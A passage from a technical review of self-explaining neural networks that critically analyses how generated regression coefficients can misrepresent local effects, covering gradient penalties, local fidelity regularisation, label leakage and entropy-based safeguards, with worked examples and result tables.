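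Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, turn the self-explaining network into a model of such series, which they call generalised vector autoregression:

x_t = Σ_k Ψ_k(x_{t−k}) x_{t−k} + ε_t

The vector x_t holds the values of all p series at time t, k counts the steps back in time, and ε_t is noise. Each Ψ_k is a generator network that outputs p² coefficients, one for the influence of each series on every series, itself included. With 20 series, that is 400 coefficients for each step back. In vector autoregression, the ordinary linear version, these coefficients are constant.

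In training, Marcinkevičs and Vogt replace the gradient penalty with a penalty on changes in the coefficients between successive times, and add another that shrinks unneeded coefficients towards zero. To measure the strength of a link, they compute, for each lag, the median absolute coefficient over time, and then take the largest of these medians. A link that is active less than half the time can therefore get a strength near zero.

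The strengths are never exactly zero, so the method needs a threshold. The two researchers train a second model on the same data in reverse order, where they expect the arrows to point the other way. They choose the threshold at which the two models' graphs agree best after flipping the arrows in one of them. Earlier work proved that time reversal is valid for linear processes, but for nonlinear ones it is a heuristic.

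A graph made this way can miss a real influence. Suppose the next value of series A is the product of the current values of B and C. The network can predict A perfectly by setting C's coefficient to B's value and B's coefficient to zero. B then appears to have no influence on A, even though C's coefficient depends on it. *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series* (2020) avoids this with an additive model, which keeps each series' contribution separate but can't represent such a product.

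Marcinkevičs and Vogt tested their method on simulated data, where the true graph is known. One system, Lorenz 96, contains this kind of product, and a constant F controls how nonlinear the system is. The other systems were simulated brain scans and simulated populations of predators and prey. The table gives balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of real links found and the share of absent links rejected, so random guessing scores 0.5. The last two rows apply the same measure to positive and negative influences.

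| | Linear | Best other neural method | Generalised vector autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 96, F = 10 | 0.838 | 0.956 | 0.982 |
| Lorenz 96, F = 40 | 0.585 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
| Simulated brain scans | 0.513 | 0.728 | 0.652 |
| Predators and prey | 0.635 | 0.834 | 0.961 |
| Positive influences | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.932 |
| Negative influences | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.999 |

The method usually found the links in Lorenz 96 even though its equations multiply variables together, so the theoretical problem was not serious there. Its clearest advantage was finding whether one species increases or reduces another, which the other neural methods were not designed to do. But the researchers tuned every method's settings by comparing its results with the true graph. With real data the true graph is unknown, so settings can't be tuned this way and performance could be considerably worse.

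### A separate network for every tumour

Genes regulate one another, and the pattern of regulation differs between tumours. Biologists would like a gene network for each patient, but each tumour usually provides only one sample. As Yao and colleagues explain, one sample isn't enough to estimate a patient's parameters unless the model adds structure, such as smoothness, sparsity or groups that share information.

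Ellington and colleagues share information between tumours by building each tumour's network as a blend of archetypal networks from a common dictionary. The tumour's context determines the blend and includes clinical details, mutations and the mix of cells in the sample. The researchers produce three kinds of network: correlation networks; Markov networks, whose lines show which variables remain related when all the others are held fixed; and neighbourhood networks, which predict each variable from the rest by linear regression.

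Benjamin Lengerich and others in the group had blended Bayesian networks in a similar way in 2021. The arrows in a Bayesian network must not form a loop, but blending can create one. If one archetype has an arrow from A to B and another has one from B to A, a blend of the two contains a loop. The 2021 design discouraged loops by penalizing them during training.

Because of hardware limits, Ellington and colleagues compressed the activity of known cancer genes into 50 combinations, which they call metagenes and which keep about 79% of the variation. The points in the tumour networks are these metagenes, and a line between two of them is much harder to interpret than a line between two genes. *Covariate-dependent Graphical Model Estimation via Neural Networks with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) describes a closely related method that generates the strength of every link from a set of covariates.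 It uses the raw variables as points because they already have a meaning.

No one knows the true network of a tumour, so Ellington and colleagues checked their estimated networks indirectly. They simulated two variables whose correlation depended on the context. The method recovered the true parameters even with one sample per context, as long as there were many contexts. With few contexts, it could do worse than a single network fitted to all the samples.

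On real data, they measured each network's error in predicting metagene activity in tumours left out of training. The dataset has 7,997 samples from 25 types of cancer.

| | Markov | Neighbourhood | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all tumours | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.963 |
| One network per cancer type | 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.673 |
| Generated networks | 0.322 | 0.296 | 0.529 |

The single network was bound to do badly because the compression makes the metagenes uncorrelated across the whole training set, leaving almost no linear relationships to find. The networks for each cancer type are a fairer comparison, and the generated networks had roughly an eighth to a fifth less error than those. When Ellington and colleagues left out one whole cancer type at a time, the generated networks still reduced the error for 22 of the 25. These results are good signs that the context helps to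 predict gene activity, but they don't show that any particular line in a network corresponds to real regulation.

The researchers also used the networks to predict survival. They measured concordance, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly, with 0.5 expected by chance. The networks reached 0.647, compared with 0.620 for gene activity and 0.598 for established tumour subtypes. But each network depends only on the tumour's context, not on its metagene activity, so the advantage may come from the clinical details and mutations in the context. A survival model that used the context directly would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

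Grouping thyroid cancers by their networks shows both the promise and the risk of using networks as explanations. One group had very poor survival, and its tumours had unstable chromosomes, which is a plausible biological reason for the deaths. Two other groups had no recorded deaths and differed mainly in demographic information. In one of them, almost all the patients' records didn't state their race, so the split between the two groups may reflect how hospitals filled in forms.

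## Making the coefficients mean what they appear to mean

In the example with series A, B and C, a network could predict A perfectly while giving B, a real influence, a coefficient of zero. This kind of error is possible whenever the generator network reads the features that it weights. Training on prediction error constrains only the weighted sum, and many sets of coefficients give the same sum. Designers who want the coefficients to represent local effects have to add a requirement to the training objective. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this in 2018 with the gradient penalty, and Hammer and colleagues proposed a different penalty in June 2026.

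### Why accurate predictions leave the coefficients open

Ordinary regression uses one set of coefficients for every row, so a thousand rows give a thousand equations for a handful of unknowns. A mesomorphic network, which generates a new regression for each row, has only one equation per regression. For the function y = x_1 + 3x_2 at the point (2, 4), the equation is

w_0 + 2w_1 + 4w_2 = 14

where w_0 is the intercept. The true coefficients (1, 3) satisfy it with an intercept of 0. So do the coefficients (7, 0) from Hammer and colleagues' example, and infinitely many others.

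Sharing one generator network across all rows doesn't rule out the false solutions, because even a very simple generator can give wrong coefficients almost everywhere. For example, if it outputs w_1 = 1 + x_2 and w_2 = 3 − x_1, the two products x_1x_2 cancel, and the prediction is x_1 + 3x_2 for every input. At (2, 4) the coefficients are 5 and 1 instead of 1 and 3, so the explanation reverses the order of the two effects. These coefficients also change smoothly, so a rule requiring similar explanations for similar inputs wouldn't exclude them.

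A feature can get all the credit for a score it doesn't affect. The constant function f(x) = 5 equals (5/x)·x for any nonzero x. The coefficient is 5 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 10, but the contribution is always 5, so the table would attribute the entire score to x.

Having several classes makes the coefficients more ambiguous. The probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores, so adding 10 to income's coefficient in every class's formula changes no prediction, but it makes income look decisive for whichever class the reader examines.

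A contextual explanation network is less prone to this problem if its generator network can't read the attributes. Two households with the same satellite image must then get the same formula, even if their survey answers differ. The more cases share a context, or have similar ones, the better the data determine the coefficients. If every case has its own context, each formula again has to fit only one case, and only limits on the generator network, such as a small dictionary, stop the formulas from varying freely between cases.

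### How an L1 penalty can make this worse

Kadra and colleagues apply an L1 penalty to all the generated numbers, including the intercept. Among sets of coefficients that predict equally well, it favours the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The candidates at (2, 4) compare as follows.

| Intercept | w_1 | w_2 | Prediction | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
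| 0 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 14 | 3.5 |

The last row has the smallest L1 penalty of any solution. One unit of w_2 adds 4 to the prediction, one unit of w_1 adds 2, and one unit of intercept adds 1, so the penalty for reaching 14 is smallest when all the weight is on the largest entry of (1, x_1, x_2). The false solution (7, 0) has a larger penalty than the true one, so an L1 penalty would not produce that particular error. But Hammer and colleagues' wider point holds, because the penalty favors a formula that puts all the weight on one term.

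That place depends on the size of the feature's value in the row, not on the feature's effect. At (4, 2), where y is 10, the lowest-penalty solution gives x_1 a coefficient of 2.5 and x_2 a coefficient of 0, although x_2 has three times the effect of x_1. The choice can also flip between nearly identical cases. The lowest-penalty coefficients are about (4, 0) at (3.01, 3) and about (0, 4) at (3, 3.01).

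If every feature is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the largest entry in the list is the 1 that multiplies the intercept. The formula with the smallest penalty then has only an intercept. This is common when a designer scales each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as Kadra and colleagues do. With two independent, normally distributed features, both are below 1 in absolute value in about 47% of rows. With 20 such features, almost every row has at least one larger value, and the penalty favours the feature farthest from its mean in that row.

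The collapsed network that Hammer and colleagues found fits this account. They examined it at x_1 = −0.0951 and x_2 = −0.3330, where the correct output is 0.604. At that point, the exact solution with the lowest penalty has an intercept of 0.604 and two coefficients of zero. The trained network had an intercept of 0.593 and coefficients close to zero.

But their experiment doesn't prove that the L1 penalty was the cause. They trained every network with the penalty, at a setting of 0.01 or higher. With the same setting, a different generator network gave coefficients of 0.488 and 0.702, much closer to the true 0.667 and 0.905. A real generator network also can't reproduce every jump from row to row in the solution with the lowest penalty.

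Other standard penalties do not solve the problem. If the L1 penalty exempted the intercept, a mesomorphic network could put the whole prediction there without being penalised. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared coefficients, is smallest for a given prediction when the coefficients are proportional to the feature values. At (2, 4), this would give an intercept of 0.67 and coefficients of 1.33 and 2.67. These penalties do far less damage in ordinary regression because the same coefficients have to fit all the rows.

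### Deriving the gradient penalty

When the coefficients are constants, the score is a fixed linear function of the concept values z = h(x), and each coefficient is the slope of the score with respect to its concept. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the generated coefficients to behave the same way around each input, so that θ(x) ≈ ∇_z f, where ∇_z f is the vector of those slopes.

This is hard to enforce directly, because the network computes its score from the input x and not from the concepts alone. The chain rule offers a way round. Let J_h(x) be the Jacobian of h, a table of the slopes of every concept with respect to every input. If the score depended on x only through the concepts, its slopes with respect to the inputs would be

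∇_x f = J_h(x)ᵀ ∇_z f

Replacing ∇_z f with θ(x) gives a condition that a computer can check. The gradient penalty is the distance between the two sides:

L_θ = ‖∇_x f(x) − J_h(x)ᵀ θ(x)‖

The formula becomes simpler when the model adds up its contributions, f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x). By the product rule, the slope of the score has one part from the changing concepts and one from the changing coefficients:

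∇_x f = J_h(x)ᵀ θ(x) + J_θ(x)ᵀ h(x)

Subtracting the first part leaves

L_θ = ‖J_θ(x)ᵀ h(x)‖

The penalty therefore measures how fast the score would change if the coefficients moved while the concept values stayed fixed. With raw features, it is the distance between the coefficients shown and the model's true slopes.

| Model | Coefficients | Slopes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank model with income coefficient 2.0 − 0.3x_1, at an income of 4 | 0.8 for income | −0.4 for income | 1.2 |
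| 1 + x_2 and 3 − x_1, at (2, 4) | 5 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 4.5 |
| (x_1 + 3x_2)/x_1 and 0, at (2, 4) | 7 and 0 | 1 and 3 | 6.7 |
| 5/x, at x = 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3, at (2, 4) | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 0 |

The first four models predict without error on their own terms, and the penalty separates them from the fifth. These four include the model in the second row, whose coefficients are smooth but false and would satisfy a stability requirement.

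The penalty constrains the coefficients less when the concepts are learnt. If two concepts always have the same value, constant coefficients of 2 and 2 give the same score as 4 and 0, and the penalty is zero in both cases. The penalty can make the explanation's total slope correct, but it can't divide the credit between concepts that always change together.

### What a zero penalty requires of the model

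The gradient penalty also restricts which functions the model can represent. Suppose the features are the raw inputs, there is no intercept, and the penalty is zero everywhere. Then θ(x) = ∇f(x), and since f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, the model must satisfy

f(x) = x · ∇f(x)

If we multiply all the inputs by a positive number t, the output f(tx) changes with t at the rate x · ∇f(tx), which equals f(tx)/t by the same equation. Only functions proportional to t change at this rate, so f(tx) = t·f(x). Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree one.

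This rule would be strange for a bank, because an applicant with twice the income and twice the debt must get exactly twice the score. Doubling a score never changes its sign, so the decision can depend only on the ratio of debt to income. If the bank shifts its features so that each has an average of zero, an exactly average applicant must get a score of 0 and a repayment probability of 50%, regardless of the data. The model also can't represent the constant 5 or the product x_1x_2.

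A very strong penalty should therefore reduce accuracy unless the true function is homogeneous. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy on raw features from COMPAS and breast cancer data. But a moderate penalty often raised accuracy, probably because it reduced overfitting. In practice, training never reduces the penalty to exactly zero and checks it only at the training cases.

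An intercept that varies with the input removes the restriction. The coefficients can then be the slopes of any smooth function f, with the intercept making up the difference, θ_0(x) = f(x) − x · ∇f(x). Each explanation is the tangent plane to f at x. The penalty also discourages solutions in which the intercept produces the whole prediction, because if all the coefficients were zero, the penalty would equal the full size of the model's slope.

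### Exact slopes that jump

Some ordinary networks already meet the zero-penalty condition. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proved that a ReLU network without biases, the constants that each layer normally adds, satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x) · x exactly. An analyst can therefore use the slopes of such a network as its coefficients. These coefficients are exact local effects, and their products with the inputs add up to the score.

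If the network has biases b, the two researchers add a second term:

f(x) = ∇_x f(x) · x + ∇_b f(x) · b

The second term acts as the variable intercept. It may be large because it includes the running averages that many image networks use to rescale their layers. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these averages are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

They also explain the problem with leaving the intercept out of an explanation. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each. With n features, a region has n slopes and an intercept, one more number than a list of n contributions can hold, so no such list can both account for the score and depend only on the region.

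Integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, averages each feature's slope along a straight line from a baseline input and multiplies it by the feature's change from the baseline. In one of Srinivas and Fleuret's examples, the function is 3x_1 + x_2 wherever both features exceed 1. With a baseline of zero, the method credits x_1 and x_2 with 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but with 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The features' ranking reverses even though the slopes are the same at both points.

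Homogeneous networks avoid this conflict. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for these networks, slope times input equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The two are equal because integrated gradients averages the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input, and in these networks the slopes are constant along any line from the origin.

But exact slopes can still make poor explanations. The function max(x_1, x_2) is a small ReLU network without biases. At (3.01, 3) its coefficients are 1 and 0, and at (3, 3.01) they are 0 and 1. Each formula is exact at its own point but wrong at the other, even though the points differ by only 0.01 in each coordinate. The gradient penalty is zero at both points, because the coefficients are constant within each region and jump only at the border, where training cases almost never fall.

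Any ReLU network therefore provides local effects in the strict sense, without a generator network or special training. It is harder to get a formula that stays roughly right over a distance that matters to the reader.

### Local fidelity regularisation

A slope describes an infinitely small change, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of a realistic one. The function x + 0.1·sin(100x) looks like a straight line with a slope of 1 and a faint ripple, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. A gradient penalty would push the coefficient to follow these swings. Hammer and colleagues object to slopes for this reason and instead compare the formula with the model at nearby points.

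Their method, local fidelity regularisation, goes through these steps for every training row, which they call the anchor:

1. Pick a random neighbour x′ of the anchor x with the same class, or a similar target value in regression.
2. Create a synthetic point on the line between them, x̃ = x + α(x′ − x), where α is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Apply the anchor's formula to the synthetic point, which gives w_0(x) + Σ w_j(x)·x̃_j.
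4. Run the full network on the synthetic point, so that it generates new coefficients, and take the squared difference between the two predictions.

The penalty is the average over K synthetic points, and γ controls its weight. The method for interpolating these points comes from SMOTE, a technique for creating extra examples of rare classes. Interpolation fills the gaps in tables with many columns, where even the nearest real rows may be far apart.

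We return to y = x_1 + 3x_2 with the anchor (2, 4) and assume that the network predicts correctly everywhere. The table gives the squared error of each formula at two synthetic points.

| Formula at the anchor | Error at (2.5, 4.5) | Error at (2.5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0 and 3.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Intercept of 14 only | 4 | 12.25 |

At (2.5, 5) both features have grown by a quarter, and two false formulas look perfect. If all the neighbours lay in that direction, the penalty could not tell them from the truth. A little algebra shows the general rule. The anchor's formula is exact at the anchor, so for a small step Δ its error is approximately

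(∇f(x) − w(x)) · Δ

Local fidelity regularisation is therefore close to a gradient penalty restricted to the directions in which the data vary. If income and debt always rise together among similar applicants, neither the data nor this penalty can separate their effects. The full gradient penalty does separate them, but only by using the model's behaviour for applicants unlike any in the data.

Choosing neighbours of the same class also has a drawback. The synthetic points for a refused applicant lie between refused applicants, so the penalty does little to check the formula across the boundary between refusal and approval. A refused applicant would probably care most about changes in the direction of approval.

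For larger steps, the penalty also discourages curvature. With the test function y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2, even the exact slopes leave an error of Δ_1Δ_2 at the synthetic point. A strong penalty can reduce this error only by flattening the model, which must lower accuracy once the penalty is strong enough.

### Computing cost and an earlier version

The gradient penalty requires double backpropagation. Training makes one backward pass through the network to calculate the slopes of the score, and a second to calculate how those slopes depend on the network's weights. Hammer and colleagues argue that this greatly increases memory use and computing time on large tables, and they call their own penalty efficient.

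They publish no timings, and either method could be faster. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the features, but each class score needs its own pass. Local fidelity regularisation avoids the second derivative but must run the network on K extra points for every row. With a single score and a large K, it could well be slower.

The idea of checking a linear formula on neighbours is older. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) used it to train ordinary networks that post-hoc methods could explain more accurately. The team included Al-Shedivat and Xing, who also helped design contextual explanation networks. The method samples points around each training case, fits a linear formula to the network's predictions at those points, and penalizes the error that remains. It needs at least as many points as there are features, and the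 computation for the fit grows with the cube of the number of features. A version that needs less computation varies one random feature at a time. A mesomorphic network doesn't need the fit because it already outputs a formula.

Plumb and colleagues found that their penalty reduced the errors of post-hoc explanations by at least 25% and often by more than half. Prediction error fell on three datasets and stayed about the same on most others. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties brought no such improvement. In one house-price example, LIME's explanation of a normally trained network gave weight to all 11 features. With the neighbourhood penalty, four of the weights rounded to zero at one decimal place, although the penalty has no term that favours short explanations. Plumb and colleagues also had people use explanations to change a model's prediction, and the task was easier with the penalized models.

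They also compared their method directly with a self-explaining neural network. At one setting, their model was significantly more accurate, but its explanations were slightly worse. At a stronger setting, the two models were equally accurate, and theirs gave much better explanations. This is some evidence that a neighbourhood penalty balances accuracy and explanation quality better than the gradient penalty does, though the two models also differed in architecture.

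### What the new penalty achieved

Hammer and colleagues tested local fidelity regularisation on the function y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 with a little noise. They used 2,000 training rows and two generator networks, a plain one and TabResNet. All four models kept an L1 penalty of 0.01 because it improved predictions. The table shows the results for one test row.

| | True | Plain, without | Plain, with | TabResNet, without | TabResNet, with |
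|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 | 0.888 | 0.967 |
| Effect of x_1 | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Effect of x_2 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.702 | 0.904 |
| Squared error on test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 | 0.0444 | 0.0244 |

For the plain generator, the penalty turned useless coefficients into nearly correct ones with almost no loss of accuracy. For TabResNet, it improved both the coefficients and the accuracy, although the estimated effect of x_1 is still 15% too small. The test reports coefficients for only one arbitrarily chosen row, so an average over all 500 test rows would be far more convincing. The plain network also did best with the strongest penalty in the search, so the best value may lie beyond the range tested.

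In real data nobody knows the true effects, so the researchers measured how well each formula predicted the network's own output at nearby points. They chose γ by weighting accuracy and the improvement in this measure equally. At the values they typically chose, the formulas' error was 50 to 100 times smaller than without the penalty. A low error means that the coefficients describe the network's behavior, which may differ from the true effects.

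The seven datasets on which they had compared mesomorphic networks with standard methods give the following AUROC scores.

| | Logistic regression | CatBoost | Mesomorphic, without | Mesomorphic, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-g | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| KC1 | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Blood Transfusion | 0.734 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Australian | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
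| Christine | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Jasmine | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| Fabert | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

The penalty raised the score on five datasets and lowered it on two. An average gain of 0.010 without margins of error is weak evidence that the penalty improves predictions, but the results suggest that better coefficients need not reduce accuracy. The worst drop was on Christine, which has 1,636 features. Tuning on the validation data gave a γ of 20, but a much weaker penalty of 0.5 would have done noticeably better on the test data.

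Logistic regression still has a slightly higher average than the improved network, and each wins on three datasets.

### Determining the coefficients in other ways

Another option is to fit each formula to more rows. TICL³, the system built on a pretrained model for tables, retrieves rows and weights them by their similarity to the case. It fits one set of corrections to all of them, so a false solution such as (7, 0) would produce errors on the neighbouring rows. Its penalty includes an L2 term, which determines how the weight is divided between two features that always move together.

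Eisenberg and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting score can be from the pretrained model's prediction. The limit grows with the neighbours' distance from the case. It concerns only the prediction, and they point out that it doesn't show that the fitted slopes improve on a simple average of the neighbours. The coefficients describe a trend among similar rows rather than local effects, because if an applicant's income changed, TICL³ would select different rows and fit a new formula.

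*LiD-GLM*, which extends generalised linear models, instead caps the Lipschitz constant of the model's nonlinear part, which is the fastest rate at which that part's output can change. For example, if a linear term has a slope of 0.8 and the nonlinear part can change by at most 0.3 per unit, the slope of their sum must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so the sign of the coefficient is certain.

A cap alone doesn't determine the coefficients, because a slope of 0.7 with a slightly different nonlinear part could give the same predictions. The design therefore uses orthogonalisation after training, which moves everything a linear formula can express into the linear part. The design gives a guarantee that neither penalty offers, but it is less flexible. LiD-GLM models matched unrestricted methods on only moderately nonlinear data, but there are no confidence intervals for their coefficients yet.

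### When LIME recovers the built-in coefficients

Al-Shedivat and colleagues asked whether LIME, applied to a trained contextual explanation network, would find the coefficients that the network had used. If it did, those coefficients would also be a faithful local description of the whole model. Their Theorem 6 shows that LIME does find them for yes-or-no predictions with linear explanations, provided that the generator network's output doesn't change too abruptly and LIME samples points close to the case.

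The theorem as stated is very weak. If θ̂ is LIME's answer and θ* the built-in explanation, it says that

P(‖θ̂ − θ*‖ > t) ≤ δ(t), where δ(t) → 0 as t → ∞

This means that extremely large errors are extremely unlikely. A method that always answered zero would also meet this condition, because its error is fixed and t eventually exceeds it.

The more useful idea in the proof is that if the sampled contexts are close to the original one, the generated coefficients are close to θ*, so a regression on the samples should recover them. If the context doesn't change at all, the score is exactly linear in the attributes. LIME then recovers the coefficients perfectly from enough varied samples, provided its usual sparsity penalty is left out, as it is in the proof.

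But the proof assumes that LIME varies the context and the attributes independently. It also measures the attributes from the case itself, using x_k − x in place of x_k for each sample k. The real score is x_k · φ(c_k), where φ(c_k) is the set of coefficients generated for context c_k, and it has two parts:

(x_k − x) · φ(c_k) + x · φ(c_k)

The proof drops the second part, which changes whenever the context changes. This does little harm when context and attributes are sampled independently, because the changes average out. If context and attributes are correlated, the regression counts those changes as an effect of the attributes.

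The bank model with an income coefficient of 2.0 − 0.3x_1 illustrates the difference. Suppose the generator network and the formula could receive different incomes, each slightly above or below 4.

| Income in the formula | Income in the generator network | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.83 | 3.237 |
| 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.77 | 3.003 |
| 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.83 | 3.403 |
| 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.77 | 3.157 |

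If LIME uses all four rows, the average contribution rises from 3.12 to 3.28 as the income in the formula rises by 0.2, so the slope is 0.8, the built-in coefficient. But a real applicant has only one income, so only the first and last rows can occur. The contribution falls by 0.08 from the first row to the last, which gives LIME a slope of −0.4.

In general, when the generator network takes the same features as input as the formula does, LIME fitted to samples close to the input recovers the slope of the whole model. This slope differs from the built-in coefficients by J_θ(x)ᵀx, and the size of that difference is the gradient penalty. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the coefficients will agree with LIME's, so training has to produce that agreement.

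Of Al-Shedivat and colleagues' studies, only the one in Uganda takes its context and attributes from separate sources. In the others, the attributes come from the same images, reviews or patient records as the context. Deleting a word from a film review, for instance, changes both the generator network's input and the word counts in the formula. An analyst could keep the original text and alter only the counts, but no real review would match that combination, and LIME would only return the coefficients that the network had already produced.

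## Stopping the generator network from deciding the answer alone

A coefficient can give the exact local effect of an input that plays no real part in the decision. Suppose that in a bank's training data every applicant from the north repaid and every applicant from the south defaulted. The generator network uses only the district as input. It sets the coefficient per $1,000 of monthly income to 1.5 in the north and −1.5 in the south, and sets the debt coefficient and the offset to zero. If all monthly incomes lie between $2,000 and $8,000, northern scores run from 3 to 12 and southern scores from −3 to −12. Every northern applicant therefore gets a repayment probability of at least 95%, and every southern applicant gets at most 5%.

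A northern applicant who earns $4,000 would get the same decision at any other income in the range, yet the explanation would show that income contributed 6.0 to the score, which looks like a good reason for the approval. The contributions add up exactly, and the coefficients are true slopes because a raise doesn't move anyone to another district, so the gradient penalty is zero. Fixing the offset wouldn't help either, since this network doesn't use it. This is label leakage, in which the generated formula determines the answer regardless of the values of its features.

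### The toy data

Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe this failure in their own design and illustrate it with artificial points in three dimensions. Each point's height is its context, and its two horizontal coordinates are its attributes. No single plane separates the two classes, but height alone can tell them apart. The network has a dictionary of two linear models and selects one for each height.

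When the researchers trained the network for accuracy alone, it used one model for the points of one class and the other model for the rest, so neither model had to separate the classes. After they added a term to the training objective, the network chose models that separated the classes by their attributes. In data like these, that is possible only if contexts with different answers share a model.

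The example also shows that a small dictionary is no protection, because two entries are enough to announce a yes or a no.

### Conditional entropy

The term that Al-Shedivat and colleagues added rewards conditional entropy, H(Y | θ), which measures how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who sees the generated model θ but not the attributes:

H(Y | θ) = −Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_y P(y | θ) log₂ P(y | θ)

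The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the outcomes among the cases that receive the same model. The outer sum averages these entropies, weighting each model by how often the network uses it. With two classes, the entropy for one model depends only on the proportion of its cases in each class.

| Split of outcomes | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 |
| 70/30 | 0.88 |
| 80/20 | 0.72 |
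| 90/10 | 0.47 |
| All one class | 0 |

In the bank example the entropy is zero, because we can tell from the formula alone who will repay. If the entropy is high and the network is still accurate, the missing information must come from the attributes.

How high H(Y | θ) should be depends on the data. If 90% of all applicants repay, it can't exceed 0.47 bits, even when the choice of formula gives no information about the answer. The better test is how far H(Y | θ) falls below H(Y), the entropy of the outcomes over all cases. That difference is the amount of information the choice of formula gives about the answer.

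### Estimating the entropy during training

Networks train on mini-batches, small groups of cases that the computer processes together. In an earlier version of their paper, Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimate the entropy by taking the model generated for case i, applying it to the attributes of every case j in the batch B, and averaging the predicted probabilities. The average stands in for P(y | θ):

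H(Y | θ) ≈ −(1/|B|) Σ_i Σ_y P(y | x_i, φ(c_i)) · log₂[(1/|B|) Σ_j P(y | x_j, φ(c_i))]

Training then minimizes the prediction error minus a multiple of this estimate. For the leaking bank, the northern formula predicts repayment for everyone in the batch, so the average is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the reward is almost zero. Both versions of the paper leave out the minus signs in the entropy formulas, so maximizing the printed expression would minimize the entropy and encourage leakage.

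The paper calls the estimate unbiased, but it is biased, because the logarithm of an average over a few cases does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true value. Suppose a formula gives a definite yes to half of all applicants and a definite no to the other half, so the true value is 1 bit. In batches of two, both applicants get the same answer half the time, and the estimate is 0. Otherwise it is 1, so it averages 0.5. In batches of ten it averages 0.92, and in batches of a hundred the error hardly matters.

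The attributes also come from the wrong cases, and a larger batch doesn't fix this. P(y | θ) concerns only the cases that receive the model θ, so the attributes should come from P(x | θ), but the batch draws them from all cases, P(x). If a formula would refuse half of all applicants but the network uses it only in a district where everyone repays, the true entropy for that formula is 0, but the estimate is 1 bit.

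The final version of the paper instead draws the attributes from P(x | c), that is, from cases with the same context. This seems to make matters worse, because the formula, calculated exactly, then gives the uncertainty that remains once the context is known. In the toy data, that uncertainty is zero for any accurate network, whether or not its planes are meaningful, so the term couldn't favour the good solution. Al-Shedivat and colleagues suggest approximating these draws by slightly altering the attributes of the case itself. That may solve the problem, since an altered point can cross a plane that runs between the classes but not one that lies far from all the data.

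In their experiments, the entropy term made the networks rely more on their explanations, and it generally left accuracy unchanged until its weight became very large, about ten times the prediction loss. The weight they used in the published case studies is unclear. The tables of settings in the earlier version list weights for the L1 and L2 penalties but none for the entropy term.

### Testing Proposition 4

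Al-Shedivat and colleagues' Proposition 4 turns the entropy into a guarantee. Suppose the network is right at least 1 − ε of the time and H(Y | θ) is at least δ. Define the contribution of the explanations as the network's accuracy minus the accuracy of predicting from θ alone. Then

contribution ≥ (δ − 1)/log₂|Y| − ε

where |Y| is the number of classes.

With two classes, as in the poverty study and the film reviews, the proposition provides no guarantee. The entropy can't exceed 1 bit, so the fraction is at most zero, and subtracting ε leaves a bound of zero or less. With ten classes, the entropy can reach 3.32 bits and the bound can reach 0.70 − ε, but only if the classes are equally common and the formula provides no information about the class. Even with ten classes, there is no guarantee if the entropy is 1 bit or less.

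The idea behind the proposition is better than the statement. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to error. If p is the error rate of someone who sees only θ, and H(p) is the entropy of a split of p to 1 − p, then

H(p) + p · log₂(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(Y | θ)

The proof replaces H(p) with its largest possible value, 1. With two classes, log₂(|Y| − 1) is zero, so H(p) is the only term on the left, and replacing it leaves no useful bound. If we keep it, the inequality becomes H(p) ≥ H(Y | θ). If H(Y | θ) is 0.88 bits, nobody could predict the class from the formula alone with less than 30% error. If the full network errs on 5% of cases, the attributes account for at least 25 points of its accuracy.

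### Rereading the poverty study

In the study of Ugandan households, where the network used two dictionary entries, Al-Shedivat and colleagues report entropies of about 77% for one entry and 72% for the other. They consider these values high and say that the values, together with the network's accuracy, justify confidence in the explanations.

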